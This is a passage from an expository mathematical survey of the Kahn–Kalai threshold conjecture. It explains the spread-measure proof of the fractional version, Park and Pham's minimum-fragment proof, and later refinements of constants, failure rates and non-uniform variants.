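Alweiss and colleagues first reduced the sunflower problem to spread families. Suppose a family has more than κ^w sets with w elements each, for some number κ. If the uniform distribution on the family is not (1/κ)-spread, then some set A lies in more than a fraction κ^(−|A|) of its members. Take the largest such A, keep the members that contain it, and delete A from each of them. The resulting family is (1/κ)-spread, and adding A back to each set in any sunflower it contains gives a sunflower in the original family.

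If each element is coloured at random with one of k colours, the elements of any one colour form a random subset of density 1/k. Suppose such a subset contains a set from the family with probability greater than 1 − 1/k. Then the k failure probabilities add up to less than 1, so in some colouring every colour class contains a set from the family. These k sets are disjoint, so they form a sunflower.

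The sunflower problem has become a threshold question about how large the spread κ of a family of sets of size w must be before a random subset of density 1/k is likely to contain one of the sets. Janson's inequality shows that κ at least of order w is enough, but this only recovers a sunflower bound like w^w. Alweiss and colleagues showed that κ can be as small as log w·log log w, up to a factor that depends on k.

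Their method reveals the random subset in rounds. Let W be the part revealed in the first round, which has low density. A typical set S from the family has few elements in W, but W ∪ S usually contains other sets from the family, some with fewer elements outside W than S has. For perfect matchings, such sets can be found by swapping partners. Suppose S pairs x₁ with y₁ and x₂ with y₂, and W contains the edges x₁y₂ and x₂y₁ instead. Swapping gives a perfect matching S′ with two more edges in W. Most useful swaps involve longer cycles of partners, but they work the same way.

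The proof replaces S with S′∖W, the part of S′ that is still missing, which always lies inside S. If a later round supplies S′∖W, the rounds together contain all of S′. Each new set is a subset of the one it replaces, so no fixed set A lies in more sets than before, and the family remains spread as long as most sets have a replacement. After enough rounds, the sets are small enough for Janson's inequality to finish the proof.

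The block example shows that this method cannot prove the full sunflower conjecture. With w blocks of log₂ w elements each, the uniform distribution on the minimal members is (1/log₂ w)-spread, but a random half of the elements misses at least one block with probability about 63 per cent. But once each block has at least k elements, the minimal members include many sunflowers, such as k sets that agree in every block but one.

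### The proof of the fractional conjecture

Frankston and colleagues noticed that the statement about random subsets was close to what Talagrand's conjecture required. Let H be a list of sets of at most ℓ elements, possibly with repetitions, such that any fixed set A is contained in at most a fraction a^|A| of them. They proved that a random subset of density K·a·log ℓ contains a set from H with probability tending to 1 as ℓ grows. Talagrand's conjecture follows by taking H to be the minimal members of F, repeated so that a uniform choice from H has the distribution of the spread measure that duality provides, with a about 2q_f(F).

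The main lemma concerns a single round. Suppose the sets in H have at most r elements, let n be the size of X, and let W be a random subset with exactly pn elements, where p = C·a for a large constant C. For each Z that contains a set from H, choose one such set in advance. Given W and a set S in H, let S′ be the set chosen for Z = W ∪ S. The pair (S, W) is *bad* if S′∖W has more than 0.9r elements. The lemma is that, on average over W, the pair (S, W) is bad for at most a fraction C^(−r/3) of the sets S in the list.

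The proof counts bad pairs by describing each one with as little information as possible. Here N is the number of possible sets W, |H| is the length of the list, and s is the size of S.

1. Record Z = W ∪ S. It has at most s more elements than W, and there are at most N·p^(−s) possibilities.
2. The set S′ depends only on Z. Record A = S ∩ S′, which is one of at most 2^r subsets of S′. Any element of S′ outside W must belong to S, so A includes all of S′∖W. In a bad pair, the size t of A is therefore more than 0.9r.
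3. Record which set containing A is S. By the spread condition there are at most a^t·|H| candidates.
4. Record which elements of S belong to W, for which there are at most 2^s possibilities.

These four records determine S and W. Multiplying the numbers of possibilities gives at most

N·|H|·4^r·a^t·p^(−s)

bad pairs, out of N·|H| pairs in total. If s = r and t is close to 0.9r, the last two factors come to about C^(−r)·a^(−0.1r). For perfect matchings, 1/a is n/e, so C would have to grow like n^0.1 for the bound to be of any use. Alweiss and colleagues dealt with this by shrinking the sets by only a small proportion, about 1/log log w, in each round. For sunflowers, where 1/a is not much larger than log w, this cost them only a factor of log log w.

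Frankston and colleagues removed the loss by using the fact that S lies inside Z as well as containing A. Z is roughly a random set of density p, so a set with s − t elements besides A should lie inside it with probability about p^(s−t). One would therefore expect at most a^t·p^(s−t)·|H| candidates in the third step. Call a pair typical if, for every subset A of S with more than 0.9r elements, the actual number of candidates is at most C^(r/2) times this estimate. For typical pairs, the powers of p and a combine into (p/a)^(−t) = C^(−t), and the total is at most

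N·|H|·4^r·C^(r/2)·C^(−0.9r) = N·|H|·(4/C^0.4)^r.

In the remaining pairs, called *pathological*, Z contains far more sets from H around some large part of S than expected. To count them, we first choose S, in at most |H| ways, and then consider the part of Z outside S. For a given part U of S, the expected number of sets from H that contain U and otherwise lie in a random set of density about p is at most a^|U|·(2p)^(s−|U|)·|H|. By Markov's inequality, the number exceeds this average by the required factor for at most a fraction (2/√C)^r of the choices. Recording A, U and S ∩ W multiplies the count by at most 8^r, so there are at most N·|H|·(16/√C)^r pathological pairs.

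For large C, the two bounds together are below N·|H|·C^(−r/3), which proves the lemma. With these exponents, C has to exceed 4^15, or about a billion, so the constant K in the theorem is very large.

### Where the logarithm enters

After each round, the proof discards the bad sets and replaces every other S with S′∖W, which has at most 0.9r elements. It then repeats the step with a new random set, drawn from the elements not used in earlier rounds. If there are m rounds, the lemma and Markov's inequality make it very likely that each round discards at most a fraction 1/(2m) of the list. At least half of the list then survives all the rounds, which worsens the spread by at most a factor of 2.

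The rounds stop when the sets have at most √(log ℓ) elements. For perfect matchings with n = 1000, the sizes fall from 1,000 to 900, then to 810, and are below √(log 1000) ≈ 2.6 after 57 rounds. The proof then adds a last random set of density a·log ℓ. Janson's inequality bounds the chance of failure at this step by 2·exp(−√(log ℓ)/2), because random sets with so few elements rarely overlap.

Each round adds C·a to the density and shrinks the sets by a constant factor, so the number of rounds is proportional to log ℓ and the total density is of order a·log ℓ.

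A second theorem in the same paper shows that most of this density is needed only for the last few elements. Frankston and colleagues proved that if each element of X has an independent random weight between 0 and 1, the lowest total weight of a set in H is very likely to be at most K·a·ℓ, with no logarithm. After i rounds, at most 0.9^i·ℓ elements are still missing, and each further round raises the limit on a missing element's weight by an amount of order C·a. The total is therefore of order C·a·ℓ·(1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + …), which is 10·C·a·ℓ.

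For an n-by-n table of random costs, this means that the minimum total cost of choosing one entry from every row and column stays bounded as n grows. Some row will have no entry below about (log n)/n, but few rows are like that. In the three-dimensional version, one chooses n cells of an n-by-n-by-n array so that each layer in each direction contains exactly one. Alan Frieze and Gregory Sorkin had shown that the expected minimum cost lies between orders 1/n and (log n)/n, and the new theorem established that it is of order 1/n.

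The logarithmic factor is necessary for perfect matchings because the random graph must have no isolated vertices. Frankston and colleagues did not know whether the logarithm in their proof comes from this obstacle or only coincides with it. Triangle factors give reason to doubt a connection, because they need a factor smaller than log n.

### The limits of duality

The theorem bounds the threshold in terms of q_f, whereas Kahn and Kalai had conjectured a bound in terms of q. If q_f were much larger than q for some property, its threshold could be far above q·log ℓ without contradicting the theorem. Proving the original conjecture by the same route would require a spread measure at any density where F has no small ordinary cover. Duality does not guarantee one, because F may still have a small weighted cover at that density, which would rule out a spread measure.

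Connectedness on three vertices is a small example of the difficulty, simplified here to covers made of single edges. An ordinary cover needs at least two edges, for a total of 2p, but giving each of the three edges a weight of 1/2 lowers the total to 1.5p. The best dual solution gives each of the three pairs of edges a value of p/2. These values sum to 1.5p, which proves that no weighted cover of this kind has a smaller total. But no dual solution can prove that ordinary covers need 2p, because any bound from a dual solution also applies to weighted covers. Park and Pham write that without duality the starting point of the proof "immediately disappears".

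All the consequences of the original conjecture that Frankston and colleagues knew of followed just as easily from the fractional theorem. They thought the most likely route to the original conjecture was to prove Talagrand's other conjecture, that q and q_f agree up to a constant factor. Park and Pham's 2022 proof took a different route, keeping the random rounds but replacing spread measures with a count of what they call minimum fragments.

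## The 2022 proof by Park and Pham

Jinyoung Park and Huy Tuan Pham posted their six-page proof online on 31 March 2022, and the *Journal of the American Mathematical Society* published it in 2024. Park was then an assistant professor at Stanford University and had proved the fractional theorem with three coauthors. Pham was a doctoral student at Stanford.

Park and Pham had been working for months on another of Talagrand's problems, which concerns the largest of many random sums and also involves finding a small cover of an unlikely event. In that problem, an element can have a different weight in each sum. They explain in *On a conjecture of Talagrand on selector processes* (2022) that this difficulty led them to the idea of a minimum fragment. In March they saw that a simpler form of the idea might settle the Kahn–Kalai conjecture, and according to White (2022), in *Math Magic*, they confirmed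 it in one night. Pham told Quanta Magazine that the conjecture "was not in our mind at all", but Park had thought about it before. In IAS's *Jinyoung Park and Huy Tuan Pham Prove the Kahn-Kalai Conjecture*, Avi Wigderson, whose group she had been in the previous year, said she had worked "relentlessly on this conjecture and related ones".

In *Amazing*, a blog post written two days after the preprint, Kalai (2022) wrote that comparing q and q_f was the only path to a proof that people had seen. Kahn had thought so too. Kalai also recalled that he and Kahn, while looking for a counterexample, had found only stronger forms of their conjecture, which they could not disprove either. Kahn told Quanta Magazine that a problem people had thought hopeless had turned out to be "not even hard". In July 2026 Park lectured on the conjecture and two related ones at the International Congress of Mathematicians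 (Combinatorics and more, *ICM 2026*, 2026).

### The statement they proved

Let X be a set of n elements, and let H be a non-empty family of subsets of X, each with at most ℓ elements, where ℓ is at least 2. A cover of H is *light* at density p if the sum of p^|S| over its sets S is at most 1/2. Park and Pham proved the following theorem.

There is a constant L such that, if every cover G of H satisfies Σ_{S∈G} p^|S| > 1/2, then a uniformly random set of Lp·log ℓ·n elements of X contains a member of H with probability tending to 1 as ℓ grows.

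The Kahn–Kalai conjecture follows from applying the theorem to the family H of minimal members of an increasing property F. Let p be any value above q(F). By the definition of q(F), no family G with Σ_{S∈G} p^|S| ≤ 1/2 covers H. Let M = Lp·log ℓ·n. A random subset of X that includes each element independently with probability 2M/n has 2M elements on average. Whenever it has at least M elements, it contains a uniformly random set of M elements, and by the theorem that set contains a member of H with probability above 3/4 if ℓ is large enough.

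By Chebyshev's inequality, the chance that the random set has fewer than M elements is at most 2/M. To bound M from below, note that the n one-element sets cover H, and the sum of p^|S| over these sets S is np. Since p > q(F), this sum is more than 1/2, so M > (L log ℓ)/2. With L above 1,000, M is above 340, and the property holds at density 2Lp·log ℓ with probability above 1/2. Hence p_c(F) ≤ 2L·p·log ℓ. Since p can be as close to q(F) as we like, the conjecture follows with K = 2L.

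The bound is trivially true if 2Lp·log ℓ is greater than 1. For small ℓ, the probability in the theorem may be below 3/4, so Park and Pham use a constant multiple of ℓ as the size limit instead. The sets in H are still within this limit, and the logarithm grows by at most a constant factor.

The theorem states that either H has a low-weight cover or the random set very probably contains a member of H. To prove it, Park and Pham reveal the random set in rounds and build a cover at the same time. They show that at the end either the random set contains a member of H or the cover is complete, and that the cover very probably has low weight. If H has no low-weight cover, the cover they build is rarely complete, so the random set usually contains a member of H.

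### The minimum fragment

As in the 2019 proof, a random set W together with a few elements of a member S of H may contain another member S′, so only S′∖W is still missing. Any such S′ works in the 2019 proof, but Park and Pham choose one that makes S′∖W as small as possible.

Look at every member S′ of H that lies inside W ∪ S, and choose one with as few elements as possible outside W. Those elements form the *minimum fragment*

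T(S,W) = S′∖W.

If several members tie, any of them can be chosen. At least one candidate always exists, since S lies inside W ∪ S. The minimum fragment is a subset of S because S′ is contained in W ∪ S.

Take three blocks of three elements, {a₁, a₂, a₃}, {b₁, b₂, b₃} and {c₁, c₂, c₃}, and let H be the 27 sets with one element from each block. Let W = {a₁, a₂, b₃} and S = {a₃, b₁, c₂}. These have no element in common, so all three elements of S are outside W. The union W ∪ S contains three a's, two b's and one c, so six members of H lie inside it. Compare three of them:

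| Member S′ inside W ∪ S | Elements outside W |
|---|---|
| {a₃, b₁, c₂} | a₃, b₁, c₂ |
| {a₁, b₁, c₂} | b₁, c₂ |
| {a₁, b₃, c₂} | c₂ |

W has no element in the third block, so every member of H inside W ∪ S must contain c₂, and the minimum fragment of S is {c₂}. In a block construction like this, the minimum fragment of S always consists of the elements of S in the blocks that W misses. For this W, the 27 members of H have only three minimum fragments, {c₁}, {c₂} and {c₃}.

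For perfect matchings, the minimum fragment can be the whole matching. With two vertices on each side, let W contain only the edge x₁y₂. If S = {x₁y₁, x₂y₂}, then S is the only perfect matching in W ∪ S and shares no edge with W, so the minimum fragment is S. For the other perfect matching, {x₁y₂, x₂y₁}, the minimum fragment is the single edge x₂y₁.

### One round

After seeing W, divide the members of H according to the size of their minimum fragments.

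Park and Pham put T(S,W) into a family U(W) if it has at least 0.9ℓ elements, and into a family H′ if it has fewer. Since T(S,W) is a subset of S, it covers S, and so does any set that covers T(S,W). A cover of H′, together with U(W), is therefore a cover of H.

Large fragments can go into the cover immediately because each fragment T adds only p^|T| to the cover's total weight, which is tiny when T is large. Small fragments would add too much weight, but they leave fewer elements for a later sample to contain.

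In the matching example with ℓ = 2, the limit is 0.9ℓ = 1.8, so the fragment {x₁y₁, x₂y₂} goes into the cover and {x₂y₁} passes to the next round. In the block example, the limit is 0.9ℓ = 2.7, so all three fragments pass to the next round.

### The counting lemma

Each set S in U(W) contributes only a small term p^|S|, but the sum of these terms could still be large if U(W) contained many sets. The main lemma shows that if W is a uniformly random set of w = Lpn elements, where L is a sufficiently large constant, then the expected value of this sum is less than L^(−0.8ℓ).

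The lemma's only assumption about H is that its members have at most ℓ elements. To prove it, fix a size t of at least 0.9ℓ and count the pairs (W, T) in which T is a minimum fragment of size t for W. Each such pair adds p^t to the total cost, so bounding the number of pairs bounds the average cost.

Instead of choosing W and then T, first choose their union, Z = W ∪ T. W and T have no common element, so Z has w + t elements. The number of sets of this size is

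C(n, w + t) = C(n, w) · (n − w)/(w + 1) · (n − w − 1)/(w + 2) ⋯ (n − w − t + 1)/(w + t),

where C(n, w) is the number of sets of w elements. Each of the t fractions is at most n/w, which equals 1/(Lp). There are therefore at most C(n, w)·(Lp)^(−t) choices for Z.

Next, we find T inside Z. Before counting, we choose one member Ŝ(Z) of H inside each set Z that contains any. The choice can be arbitrary, but it may depend only on Z. If Z comes from a pair (W, T), it contains the member S′ of H that defined T.

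The crucial claim is that T lies inside Ŝ(Z), whichever member we chose as Ŝ(Z). Suppose T is the minimum fragment of S. Then Ŝ(Z) lies inside W ∪ T, and therefore inside W ∪ S, so Ŝ(Z) was a candidate when we looked for the minimum fragment of S. Its elements outside W all belong to T. If some element of T were not in Ŝ(Z), then Ŝ(Z)∖W would have fewer elements than T, contradicting the minimality of T.

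In the block example, W = {a₁, a₂, b₃} and T = {c₂} give Z = {a₁, a₂, b₃, c₂}. The members of H inside Z are {a₁, b₃, c₂} and {a₂, b₃, c₂}, and both contain c₂.

Since Ŝ(Z) has at most ℓ elements, it has at most 2^ℓ subsets, and T is one of them. Once we know Z and T, we also know W, because W = Z∖T. The number of pairs (W, T) with |T| = t is therefore at most

C(n, w)·(Lp)^(−t)·2^ℓ.

Multiplying by p^t and dividing by the number of sets W gives the average cost of the fragments of size t. It is at most 2^ℓ·L^(−t), and the density p has cancelled. Adding up the bounds for all t from 0.9ℓ upwards gives at most

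2^ℓ·L^(−0.9ℓ)·L/(L − 1).

This is less than L^(−0.8ℓ) once L is slightly larger than 2^10 = 1,024. For example, L = 1,100 is enough for every ℓ ≥ 1, which proves the lemma.

For ℓ = 100, 2^ℓ is about 10^30 and L^(−90) is about 10^(−274), so the average cost is below 10^(−243). For ℓ = 1, the bound is about 0.002. The cover is therefore most likely to have a large cost when only a few elements are missing.

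The idea of identifying a pair of sets from their union and a little extra information predates Park and Pham's proof. According to Park and Pham, Alweiss and colleagues took inspiration from Alexander Razborov's proof of the switching lemma, Johan Håstad's result limiting what shallow Boolean circuits can compute.

The argument also works with a definition of a fragment that does not depend on S. *A simple proof of the non-uniform Kahn-Kalai conjecture* (2023) uses the sets S∖W, for S in H, that contain no other such set. If T is one of them, then Ŝ(Z)∖W is a subset of T and therefore equals T, so Ŝ(Z) again contains T.

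### Running the rounds

Start with H₀ = H. In round i, choose a random set W_i of Lpn elements from those not used before, apply the division above to H_(i−1), and call the small fragments H_i. Let U_i be the family of large fragments. After i rounds, the limit on the size of the remaining sets is

ℓ_i = 0.9^i·ℓ.

The lemma applies in every round because it makes no assumption about how the earlier samples changed the family. Having fewer unused elements only helps, because it makes each fraction in the count of Z smaller.

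The process ends when the limit falls below 1, which takes 66 rounds for ℓ = 1000. A set with fewer than one element is empty, so the last family either contains only the empty set or has no members.

*If the last family contains the empty set, the random set contains a member of H.* Each set in H_i has the form S′∖W_i for some S′ in H_(i−1), so its union with W_i contains S′. In the same way, the union of S′ and W_(i−1) contains a set in H_(i−2). Continuing back to H₀, which is H itself, we find that the union of any set in H_i with W₁, …, W_i contains a member of H. When the set in H_i is empty, the union of W₁, …, W_i alone contains a member of H.

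*If the last family is empty, the sets in U₁, U₂, … cover H.* Let S be any set in H. In each round where its fragment is small, a smaller subset of S goes into the next family. Since the last family is empty, the fragment must have been large in some round i, and it was then added to U_i. That fragment is a subset of S, so it covers S.

The block example shows both outcomes. After W₁ = {a₁, a₂, b₃}, the remaining family consists of {c₁}, {c₂} and {c₃}. If a later sample contains c₃, for example, the minimum fragment of each of these sets becomes empty, and the samples together contain {a₁, b₃, c₃}. Suppose instead that no sample contains a c. The size limit falls from 3 to about 1.05 after ten rounds, so in the eleventh round a single element counts as large, and {c₁}, {c₂} and {c₃} go into the cover. These sets cover H because every member of H has an element in the third block, and the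 sum of p^|S| over them is 3p. This is the one-block cover that gives the simple lower bound on the threshold.

### Finishing with Markov's inequality

In round i, the average cost of the family U_i is less than L^(−0.8·ℓ_(i−1)), so the average total cost is less than the sum of these terms over all rounds. The size limit before the last round is between 1 and about 1.11, and it is larger by a factor of 1/0.9 for each earlier round. With L = 1,100, the last term is at most 0.0037, the one before it at most 0.0020, and the one before that at most 0.0010. Going further back, the terms shrink even faster, so the whole sum is below 0.008 for every ℓ.

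If U₁, U₂, … cover H, their total weight (the sum of p^|S| over their sets S) is more than 1/2, because H has no cover of weight 1/2 or less. By Markov's inequality, the probability that the weight is more than 1/2 is at most twice its average, and so below 0.016. The random set therefore contains a member of H with probability above 98 per cent.

Samples of equal size are therefore enough to prove the Kahn–Kalai conjecture, which needs only a probability above 1/2. But the theorem gives a probability that tends to 1, and this does not follow from the same count with equal samples. The last round deals with sets of about one element, so its term stays near L^(−0.8) however large ℓ is.

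Park and Pham therefore enlarge the samples in roughly the last √γ rounds, where γ is the total number of rounds, by multiplying L by √(log ℓ). For ℓ = 1000 this affects nine of the 66 rounds and increases the total sample from 66Lpn to about 81Lpn elements. In general the number of enlarged rounds is of order √(log ℓ), so the number of elements they use together is of order log ℓ·Lpn, the same as for the other rounds combined.

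In the rounds before the enlargement, the size limit is at least exp(c√(log ℓ)) for some constant c > 0. This limit grows with ℓ, so the sum of the terms from these rounds tends to 0 even with the original L. In the enlarged rounds, L√(log ℓ) replaces L, and the largest term is at most (L√(log ℓ))^(−0.8). The chance of failure is then at most of order (log ℓ)^(−0.4), which tends to 0 slowly.

Filmus leaves out this refinement in his account of the proof. He halves the size limit in each round, instead of lowering it by a tenth, and shows that the random set contains a member of H with probability above 1/6. The probability that none of four independent copies of the random set contains a member of H is then at most (5/6)⁴, or about 0.48, so their union contains a member with probability above 1/2.

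### Where the logarithm comes from

As in the fractional proof, the logarithm comes from the number of rounds, which is about 9.5·log ℓ here.

The rounds are necessary because of the factor 2^ℓ in the count. When T has at least 0.9ℓ elements, L^(−0.9ℓ) more than cancels this factor for a large enough constant L. If we tried to finish in one round by putting every non-empty fragment into the cover, T could be a single element, and the bound on the average cost would be about 2^ℓ/L. To make this small, L would have to be larger than 2^ℓ. For a triangle, where ℓ = 3, that is a constant. For a perfect matching with a thousand edges, L would have to exceed 2^1000, which is far too large to be useful, whereas 66 rounds with a constant L need far fewer random elements in total.

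In the block example, the true threshold contains a logarithmic factor. Suppose there are ℓ blocks of m elements each and p = 1/m, so that each round has density L/m. An empty block stays empty through the next round with probability about e^(−L), so the number of empty blocks falls by about this factor each round, and after about (log ℓ)/L rounds none are left. The total density is then about (log ℓ)/m, which matches the threshold. The proof uses far more rounds because its count allows for only a 10 per cent reduction in each, but the number of rounds still grows as log ℓ.

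The theorem's bound is too high for triangle factors because the lemma uses only a limit on the size of the sets in H, so every family with the same limit gets the same number of rounds. After the proof, Kalai asked what conditions would guarantee a smaller gap between the threshold and the expectation threshold, and in particular when the gap is only a constant factor.

### Doing without a spread measure

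The 2019 proof needed the spread condition because it had to recover S from Z = W ∪ S and a part of S. Park and Pham count pairs (W, T) and never recover S. Many members of H can have the same minimum fragment, but a cover needs that fragment only once. In the block example, 27 members gave three fragments. The length of H does not appear in the bound, so the proof needs no assumption about how the members of H are distributed.

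Suppose every member of H contains one particular element x, as well as one element from each of many large blocks. Since x belongs to every member, no probability distribution on H is a-spread for any a below 1, and the 2019 argument has no useful starting point. In the Park–Pham process, later samples fill the blocks, and unless some sample contains x, the fragments shrink until only {x} is left. In the last round {x} is large enough to go into the cover, where it contributes p to the sum of p^|S| over the sets S in the cover. If p is at most 1/2, this sum is within the allowed bound of 1/2, and the random set usually fails to contain a member of H because it misses x.

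The proof uses the assumption that H has no low-weight cover only once, at the end, to rule out a complete cover of low weight. The fractional proof used the corresponding assumption at the start, to obtain the spread measure.

The proof also benefits from treating arbitrary families of sets. Even if H starts as the set of perfect matchings of a graph, H₁ is a collection of partial matchings that depends on W₁ and has no particular symmetry or description. An argument that relied on special features of perfect matchings would have to recover them after every round. David Conlon told Quanta Magazine that the conjecture would be very hard to prove if one considered only graphs, and that "jumping to this abstract setting" reveals the heart of it.

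The drawback of this generality is that the final cover depends on the random samples, so it may treat the vertices of a graph differently even when the property does not. Kahn and Kalai's second conjecture requires a cover that is the same for every labelling of the vertices, and Kalai told a reader of his blog post that the Park–Pham proof does not produce one.

### How the new union removes the pathological cases

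Replacing W ∪ S with W ∪ T also simplifies the proof of the fractional version. After recording a large part of S, the 2019 proof had to find the rest of S inside Z, and the pathological cases arose in that step.

If Z = W ∪ T, there is no remainder to find, since the elements of Z outside W are exactly those of T, and T lies inside Ŝ(Z). Park and Pham remark that this removes the need to treat pathological cases separately, even when proving only the fractional theorem.

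One can check this in a few lines. Let H be a list of sets with at most r elements, such that at most a fraction a^|A| of them contain any fixed set A. Let W have density Ca, and count the pairs (S, W) for which the minimum fragment T has t > 0.9r elements. With N the number of possible sets W, there are at most N·(Ca)^(−t) choices for Z = W ∪ T and at most 2^r choices for T inside Ŝ(Z). Since S contains T, the spread condition leaves at most a^t·|H| choices for S. Multiplying these gives at most

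N·|H|·2^r·C^(−t)

pairs. The powers of a cancel exactly, so nothing is left over for a pathological case to spoil. For t near 0.9r, the last two factors come to (2/C^0.9)^r, which is already smaller than the C^(−r/3) of the 2019 lemma when C is 4. The 2019 count needed C above a billion.

Park and Pham did not try to find the best constants for their theorem. With L = 1,100, the rounds have a total density of about 10,000·p·log ℓ. In *A short proof of Kahn-Kalai conjecture*, Tran and Vu (2023) replaced the analysis of the rounds with an induction, which shortened the main argument to about a page and gave a much smaller constant.

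## Better constants, extensions and uses of the theorem since 2022

With the constants of the original proof, the theorem gives no information about the threshold for a perfect matching in a random bipartite graph with n = 1,000 vertices on each side. The expectation threshold is below e/n, or 0.0027, so the theorem's upper bound is 10,000 · 0.0027 · log 1000, which is about 190, but a density cannot exceed 1. By June 2023 other mathematicians had lowered the bound to 0.13. The true threshold is near 0.008.

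### Smaller constants

Let f(H) be the lowest cost of any cover of H at density p. Tran and Vu proved the following statement by induction on ℓ, for a large constant L.

If the members of H have at most ℓ elements and f(H) ≥ 1/2 − 1/2^(ℓ+2), then at least a fraction 2/3 + 1/2^(ℓ+2) of the subsets of X with Lp|X|·log₂(ℓ + 1) elements contain a member of H.

For ℓ = 0, the assumption f(H) ≥ 1/4 means that H is not empty, so its only member is the empty set, which is a subset of every set. For larger ℓ, we draw a random set W of 0.1·Lp|X| elements and split the minimum fragments at size 0.9ℓ, as Park and Pham did. By their count, the large fragments cost more than 1/2^(ℓ+2) for at most a fraction 1/(2·8^ℓ) of the sets W. For every other W, any cover of the small fragments costs at least 1/2 − 1/2^(ℓ+1), because adding the large fragments to it gives a cover of H. We can therefore apply the statement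 to the small fragments, whose size limit is at most ℓ − 1. The sample sizes also fit, because lowering the limit reduces log₂(ℓ + 1) by at least 0.13, while W uses only 0.1.

The same argument shows how small L can be. Suppose each step shrinks the sets to a fraction δ of their size instead of 0.9. This lowers log₂ ℓ by c = log₂(1/δ), so W may have cLp|X| elements. The large fragments then cost at most about 2^ℓ·(cL)^(−δℓ) on average, which is small for large ℓ if

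L > 2^(1/δ)/log₂(1/δ).

Halving the sets gives L = 4, while the best choice, δ ≈ 0.49, gives Tran and Vu's constant of about 3.998. For large ℓ, the threshold is therefore at most about 3.998·q·log₂ ℓ, or 5.77·q·ln ℓ.

Bryan Park and Jan Vondrák, in *A simple proof of the non-uniform Kahn-Kalai conjecture*, obtained bounds that hold for every ℓ:

p_c ≤ 4.5·q·log₂(2ℓ) and p_c ≤ 4·q·log₂(7ℓ).

The first bound is better for ℓ below about 11,000, and it gives the 0.13 for perfect matchings. The constant 3.998 comes with such a large extra term that Bryan Park and Vondrák estimate it improves on their second bound only when ℓ exceeds 2^1,000,000. They think that going much below 4 would take a new idea, because a set of ℓ elements has about 2^ℓ subsets with roughly ℓ/2 elements, each of which contributes a factor of L^(−ℓ/2), so the count works only if L is above 4. In the block example the threshold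 is at least about q·log ℓ, so the best constant for log₂ is at least log 2, or 0.69. The upper and lower bounds on the constant therefore differ by a factor of nearly six.

### The chance of failure

In practice one often wants the property to fail with probability at most some small ε rather than 1/2. Merging log₂(1/ε) independent random sets of density p_c achieves this, at a density of order q·log ℓ·log(1/ε). Bell (2023), in *The Park-Pham Theorem with Optimal Convergence Rate*, replaced this product with a sum. If no cover costs 1/2 or less at density p, then a random set of

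48·p|X|·(log₂ ℓ + log₂(1/ε))

elements contains a member of H with probability at least 1 − ε. With ℓ = 1000 and a failure chance of one in a million, the sum of the two logarithms is about 30 and their product about 200.

The term log(1/ε) is unavoidable. A random set of density D/m misses all of m given elements with probability about e^(−D). For this to be at most ε, D must be at least about log(1/ε), independently of ℓ. Tran and Vu combined their induction with Bell's theorem to replace Bell's factor with 3.998·log₂(ℓ + 1) + 96·log₂(1/ε) for small enough ε.

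### Cloning elements

The upper bound K·q·log₂ ℓ on p_c can exceed 1, even though p_c cannot. In *Thresholds and expectation thresholds for larger p*, Przybyłowski and Riordan (2023) proved that p_c ≤ 1 − exp(−K·q·log₂ ℓ) with the same K. For example, when the old bound is 0.5, the new one is 0.39.

Their idea is to replace each element of X with k clones and count the element as present if the random set contains at least one of them. If each clone is included with probability r, the element is present with probability 1 − (1 − r)^k. The expectation threshold of the cloned property is exactly q/k.

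First, take a cover of the original property and replace each set S in it by the k^|S| sets that contain one clone of each element of S. At density q/k, these sets have total weight k^|S|·(q/k)^|S| = q^|S|, the same as S has at density q. Second, take a cover of the cloned property, choose one clone of each element at random, and keep only the sets made entirely of chosen clones. These sets cover the original property. A set S is kept with probability at most k^(−|S|), so its average weight at density kq is at most q^|S|, and for some choice of clones the total weight is no more than the average. With a large k, the original theorem applies to the cloned property at very low densities, and letting k grow gives the exponential.

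The improvement is largest when K·q is large, but a trivial bound already does better there. A single minimal member has at most ℓ elements and is present with probability at least p^ℓ, so p_c is at most 2^(−1/ℓ). Keith Frankston pointed out that this bound beats the new one when ℓ ≥ 3 and K·q ≥ 1. Przybyłowski and Riordan doubt that their theorem will have applications and present it mainly for the method.

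### Elements with different probabilities

Bryan Park and Vondrák proved a version of the theorem in which each element x has its own probability q_x, as when some links in a network are likelier than others. Let the weight of a set be the product of q_x over its elements, and let the weight of a cover be the sum of the weights of its sets. If every cover has weight more than 1/2, then the union of 4⌊log₂(2ℓ)⌋ + 7 independent random sets, each containing x with probability q_x, has the property with probability above 1/2. For ℓ = 1000, that is 47 sets.

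The proof uses the same fragments. Let W be the union of L such sets, so that W contains x with probability p_x = 1 − (1 − q_x)^L. In the uniform count, each element of a fragment contributed a factor of 1/L after the density cancelled. Here x contributes a factor of q_x(1 − p_x)/p_x, which is at most 1/L for every q_x, so the probabilities cancel separately for each element.

The non-uniform theorem is harder to apply than the uniform one because the critical values form a surface of vectors of probabilities rather than a single number, and it may be unclear which of them to compare a given vector with. De Silva and Gao (2026), in *Non-uniform Kahn-Kalai, spread, variants, and applications*, call a function of the vector a threshold map if the property almost surely fails when the function is very small and almost surely holds when it is very large. They show that a threshold map always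 exists, but they build it from the probability of the property itself, so it does not help to locate the threshold. In practice, one looks for a usable map on a structured class of vectors.

Applying the theorem also requires a suitable spread measure. Numbers a_x and a random member T of the property suffice if T contains each fixed set A with probability at most the product of a_x over x in A. Then, by the same argument as for a single density, the sum of these products over the sets A in any cover is at least 1.

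De Silva and Gao tested the method on perfect matchings in a random graph whose vertices are divided into groups, where the probability of an edge depends only on the groups its endpoints belong to. They define a second graph on the same vertices, joining two vertices if the edge between them has probability at least α(log n)/s, where s is the size of the larger of their groups. If this second graph has a perfect matching for some α that tends to infinity, the random graph almost surely has one too.

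This condition is sometimes far from necessary. For example, suppose a graph has groups of 499 and 501 vertices, and every possible edge is present except those inside the larger group, which each appear with probability ρ. If one edge inside the larger group appears, matching its two endpoints leaves 499 vertices in each group, and these can be paired across the groups. The larger group has 125,250 possible edges, so ρ = 0.00001 already gives a perfect matching about 70 per cent of the time, whereas the condition requires ρ well above 0.014.

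### Trees, one at a time and all at once

For trees with at most Δ edges at each vertex, the spread measure is the uniform distribution on all placements of the tree on n labelled vertices. The calculation is short. Fix s edges that form a forest with c components, and therefore s + c vertices. To match these edges to edges of the tree, choose a tree vertex for one vertex of each component, in at most n^c ways, and then follow the edges, with at most Δ choices for each. A random placement agrees with a given matching with probability at most (e/n)^(s+c). Since c is at most s, the tree contains the fixed edges with probability at most

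n^c·Δ^s·(e/n)^(s+c) ≤ (e²Δ/n)^s.

The tree therefore appears at a density of order Δ(log n)/n.

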